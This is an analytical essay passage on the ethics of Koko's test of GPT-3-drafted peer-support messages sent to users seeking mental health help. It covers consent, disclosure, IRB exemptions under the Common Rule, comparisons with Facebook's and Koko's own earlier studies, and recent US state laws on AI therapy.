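Users can feel better even when they know they are talking to an AI. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of people who turn to ChatGPT, a 47-year-old man said he knew he wasn't talking to a human, then added, "I felt cared for and listened to." Others react much as Morris did. One participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot but still felt it was "trying to be understanding."

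## Consent and ethics review: the criticism and Koko's defence

The HAILEY researchers got consent from their participants and kept the replies away from anyone in distress, whereas Koko sent AI-assisted messages to people who had just asked for help. Critics complained that recipients knew too little about the test, could not decline it and were too vulnerable to be sent untested text. They also objected that no IRB had reviewed the plan. Morris responded to each complaint.

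### What Koko told recipients

AI-assisted messages came with a note naming Koko Bot as a collaborator, with no explanation of what the bot had done. Leslie Wolf, a law professor at Georgia State University who teaches research ethics, told NBC News that she was worried by how little information this gave people. The NBC report survives in a repost, *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users*. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond the standard of care should "overly disclose what you're doing". Luke Stark, who teaches information and media studies at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving research participants without good reason is unethical.

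Morris denied any deception. He told Vice that users "correspond with our bot all the time" and that Koko had introduced them to the idea when they joined.

Morris is right that the note was accurate, and a person did send every message. But Koko's introduction on Discord promised "real people who truly get you" and added, "Not therapists, not counselors, just people like you." Someone who believed that could easily think the bot had only delivered the message. Morris offered users' familiarity with the bot as a defence, but it makes this misreading more likely. People who joined before Koko built the feature would not have seen an explanation given at joining, unless Koko showed it to them later. A ten-word note, "AI may have written some or all of this message", would have been clear enough.

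Koko also had reason to know that the wording mattered, because its 2018 experiment had found that a robot label lowers ratings. There is no evidence that Koko kept the note vague to protect the ratings, though the vagueness may have protected them. "Deception" is too strong a word, but Wolf's complaint is still valid.

### Whether recipients could decline

Morris wrote on Twitter that the feature "was opt-in". This was true for the helpers, who chose whether to use a draft. But Koko compared ratings from the recipients, and when NBC News asked, the only way Morris could name for them to opt out was to leave the message unread.

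Recipients had a poor choice about whether to take part. They had written down their most negative thought and waited for an answer, and could stay out of the test only by giving up that answer. They also had to understand the note attached to replies that used a GPT-3 draft before they could make that choice. Koko's software could identify those replies, so Koko could have let recipients ask for replies written without a draft.

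A defender of Koko might say that recipients never had any control over how helpers write. A helper could always have copied a kind sentence from a website, and nobody thinks Koko needed permission for its stock openers. This argument is reasonable for small changes to an app, but weaker when the company supplies the whole text and records how people in distress react to it. Even if it shows that recipients didn't need a choice, Morris implied that they had one.

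### Vulnerable readers and untested text

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that language models produce plausible text without understanding the situation, so using them in sensitive settings means taking "unknown risks". Wolf feared that careless or biased text, if nobody reviewed it, could make people in mental pain feel worse. Alex John London, an ethicist who heads Carnegie Mellon University's Center for Ethics and Policy, asked how Koko had made sure that participants "were not the most vulnerable users in acute psychological crisis".

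Morris answered that a person approved each message, that Koko always directs users at higher risk to crisis lines, and that it "closely monitored the responses" during the test. These safeguards were worth having. The referrals partly answer London's criticism, although they protect only people whose posts reveal the danger. The monitoring is harder to judge because Morris didn't describe it. Even on the lower count of about 15,000 AI-assisted messages, a test of a few days would have produced thousands a day, so software presumably did most of the monitoring.

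The helper therefore provided most of the protection. Torous said that peer support can be very effective when peers have appropriate training, which users of services like Koko don't get, and that AI amplifies the problem. Bender asked who is accountable when the AI makes a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was "foisting all of the accountability" onto the volunteers who chose to use it. Morris's defence does place much of the accountability on them, because it makes an anonymous volunteer, responding in well under a minute, the main check on a system that Koko had chosen and trained.

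Morris's claim that the test "imposed no further risk" may still be correct. The fair comparison is with the replies recipients would otherwise have received, which were not always good. A journalist who asked Koko about an uncommunicative partner was told, "You should just dump him if he's not texting you." GPT-3 might have been gentler. No reported case shows that an AI-assisted message harmed anyone, but Morris's claim was a guess because Koko had no measure that would have detected moderate harm.

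Art Caplan, founding head of medical ethics at NYU's medical school, was more cautious in his criticism than headline writers were. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* he called the facts about consent "somewhat murky" and said the test was "highly unethical" if users hadn't known or agreed. He wanted clear consent, a warning that the technology was experimental, and an independent committee to check the disclosures, including one on conflicts of interest. That disclosure mattered because one of Koko's co-founders worked at OpenAI, and recipients didn't know that OpenAI's model was involved.

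### Whether Koko needed approval

The main US regulation on research with human subjects, 45 CFR 46, known as the Common Rule, did not require ethics review of Koko's test. It covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Universities generally follow it because they take federal money. Morris said that Koko had received none, and Koko was not seeking product approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which has its own review requirements.

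Several early reports misstated the law on consent and ethics review. Ars Technica and Gizmodo both wrote that experimenting on people without informed consent is illegal in the United States, and both later corrected it. Ars Technica's correction limits the law to "Federal research projects", which is slightly too narrow, since it also covers a university study with a federal grant. Gizmodo's correction mentions only that IRBs sometimes grant exceptions to consent, which could leave a reader thinking that Koko had needed one. Vice's story wrongly describes IRB review as a requirement for all research that involves human subjects and identifiable private information.

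London said that organisations the law doesn't cover ought to seek review anyway, to reduce the risks, and noted that people are "often shocked" by the gap in the law. Bender wanted a clear research question and a review before launch. Their position is more persuasive than the legal argument, because whether the law applies depends largely on who funds a study. A 16-year-old reading a message drafted by GPT-3 needs the same information whether or not a federal agency funded the study. Morris came close to conceding this when he told Gizmodo that whether such work should go through an IRB was "an important question".

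### Whether the test would have been exempt

Morris also told Vice that if this had been a university study, it "would fall under an 'exempt' category of research". He argued that Koko had collected no personal information, added no risk and deceived nobody. He also said that Koko didn't plan to publish the results, and that an earlier, more complex study had been exempt. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* adds that the participants had opted in and that a person had evaluated each reply before it went out.

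The argument about publication rests on a confusion between two parts of the rule. Section 46.102(l), reproduced in MICA's *Institutional Review Board*, an art college's guide for its own researchers, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition does not require publication, though a plan to publish is good evidence of that aim. A company that tries a feature only to decide whether to keep it is arguably not doing research, and Morris called the test "just a product feature explored".

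This is Morris's best legal argument. However, his January thread presented the outcome as a finding about machines and empathy and reported a p-value, and the definition allows that a service programme may include research. But the definition depends on what Koko designed the test to do in October, before Morris wrote the thread. A reviewer could have decided either way on whether the test was research. If it wasn't, the rule didn't apply, so the test wasn't "exempt research" either.

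If it was research, the exemption that fits best is section 46.104(d)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which covers "benign behavioral interventions", meaning changes to what people see or do, followed by questions about their reaction. The subject must be an adult and must agree beforehand to both the intervention and the collection of information. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions, the simplest being that nobody can readily identify the subjects from the records.

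Koko meets the privacy condition if, as Morris said, it stored no email addresses, phone numbers or usernames, and a short, kind message is probably benign. But the claim to an exemption fails because of the users' ages. Section 46.104(b)(3) lists the exemptions researchers can use in studies of children, and (d)(3) is not among them. New Scientist notes that Koko's own website described most of its users as adolescents. Some adolescents are 18 or 19, but many are younger, and Morris never mentioned limiting the test to adults.

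Koko's test also fails the exemption's requirement for prior agreement. HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), guidance from an advisory committee to the US health department, restricts the exemption to research in which the subject is "a knowing participant". The committee did not require a consent form. People who know that researchers will collect data while they do a task on a computer may count as having agreed, so a helper who chose to write "With Koko" might qualify, but a recipient wouldn't. The committee gives the example of a study that changes the timing of a pedestrian crossing and films how people behave, which is exempt only if the pedestrians agreed in advance. Morris said that everyone consents when they use the service, but the committee wanted agreement to the specific intervention, which general terms of use don't provide.

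No other exemption supports the claim. One covers reusing information, including data about children, without contacting the people it came from. It might have covered an outsider analysing Koko's old ratings, but not Koko sending people a new kind of message.

Losing the exemption would not necessarily have prevented the test. The advisory committee notes that some studies that don't qualify for the exemption can have a faster form of review, and IRBs can waive consent in some cases. An IRB might well have approved a version with a plainer note and only adult recipients.

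### Facebook and the study of at-risk young people

Facebook faced similar complaints in 2014 after revealing that it had altered 689,000 people's news feeds to see whether emotions spread between users. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users*, Facebook apologised and overhauled its internal review, but maintained that its terms of service should have alerted people that such experiments were possible. Morris's remark about consent on joining is the same defence, and is no stronger for Koko, because few people read terms of service. Koko behaved better in other respects, since it was trying to improve the messages people received and attached at least a vague note, whereas Facebook had also tested whether it could spread negative emotions. However, Koko ran its test on people who had asked for help, rather than people looking at their news feeds.

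A closer comparison is a study that Koko ran in August and September 2022, just before the GPT-3 test. Its software looked for 18- to 25-year-olds on Tumblr and other platforms who had posted any of more than a thousand terms suggesting a risk of self-harm. It sent them to a Koko chatbot, and those whose answers confirmed the risk entered a randomised trial. One group got a crisis hotline number, and the other got a one-minute exercise that helped them write a safety plan and included the hotline details and a GIF of a cat. The 374 participants agreed to a privacy policy and terms of service that mentioned research, but did not sign a separate consent form.

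The people who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later, and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources offered. Caplan nevertheless called the study "completely, horribly unethical", because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Morris replied that an extra consent step would "churn out a ton of people" and cut them off from help. That is a serious argument, but it would better justify a very short consent screen than no consent screen at all. Morris declined to say whether the participants had meaningfully consented.

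Unlike the GPT-3 test, this study went to an IRB. One co-author, Jessica Schleider, a psychologist then at Stony Brook University, submitted it to the university's board. The board decided that it was "not human subjects research" because Schleider's team only analysed data that Koko had already stripped of identifying details. Koko had designed the trial, recruited the participants and collected the data. The board's decision therefore covered the least risky part of the work and did not address the hard question of whether it was acceptable to randomise people at risk of self-harm on the basis of a privacy policy.

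If this was the earlier research that Morris had in mind when he told Vice that previous work "was exempt", he overstated the decision. A board that finds no human subjects research in a university's share of a project has not cleared the company's share. The case also weakens the critics' preferred remedy, IRB review, which helps only if someone asks the board to judge the whole experiment, including what the company does to its users.

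### What Koko promised

On 9 January 2023, Koko announced that its clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". Days later, Morris told NBC News by email that Koko was looking at ways to set up a third-party IRB process for product changes, and that he wanted to go beyond the industry's standard. This would address the problem at Stony Brook, because the reviewers would be judging Koko's own conduct. But Koko did not give a date, name a reviewer or commit to obeying a verdict in either announcement, and it is unclear whether either led to anything.

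### Whether state laws now reach such a test

Since 2025 several US states have passed laws on AI and mental health. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Illinois and Nevada among these states. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on the website of a mental health app, says there is no federal statute. The state laws mainly target software that talks to people directly or poses as a professional. As worded, most would not cover a message that a volunteer sends.

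The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It defines them as software that holds interactive conversations with the user and generates its text "with limited or no human oversight". The law wouldn't apply to Koko's test because recipients had no conversation with GPT-3, although a helper who sends a draft unread arguably provides very limited oversight.

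California's rules have the same gap. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers systems that can sustain a relationship with a user over several interactions. Another law, AB 489, bars AI from posing as a licensed health professional, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), but Koko had told users that its helpers were not therapists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 903, in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026).

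The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits offering an AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Koko's version of GPT-3 sounds close to that because it was trained for mental health messages, but a few kind sentences from an unlicensed stranger are not professional care. The lack of a named exemption for peer support therefore hardly matters here.

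Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals but exempts peer support, which it defines as encouragement and guidance from people with "lived experience of mental health conditions", without clinical intervention. Most of Koko's exchanges would probably qualify as peer support, though Koko didn't check whether helpers had such experience, and the Act leaves open whether a message still comes from a peer when GPT-3 wrote all of it. If it doesn't, the message might count as therapy, which the Act defines to include services to "improve" someone's mental health.

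The exemption apparently lets an untrained volunteer in Illinois use AI to draft a sympathetic message, though a licensed therapist may not do so for a client. The Act limits therapists to using AI for administrative work and tasks such as keeping notes. Its definition of consent is the strictest in these laws and excludes accepting general terms of use, but it requires such consent only when a licensed professional uses AI with recorded or transcribed sessions.
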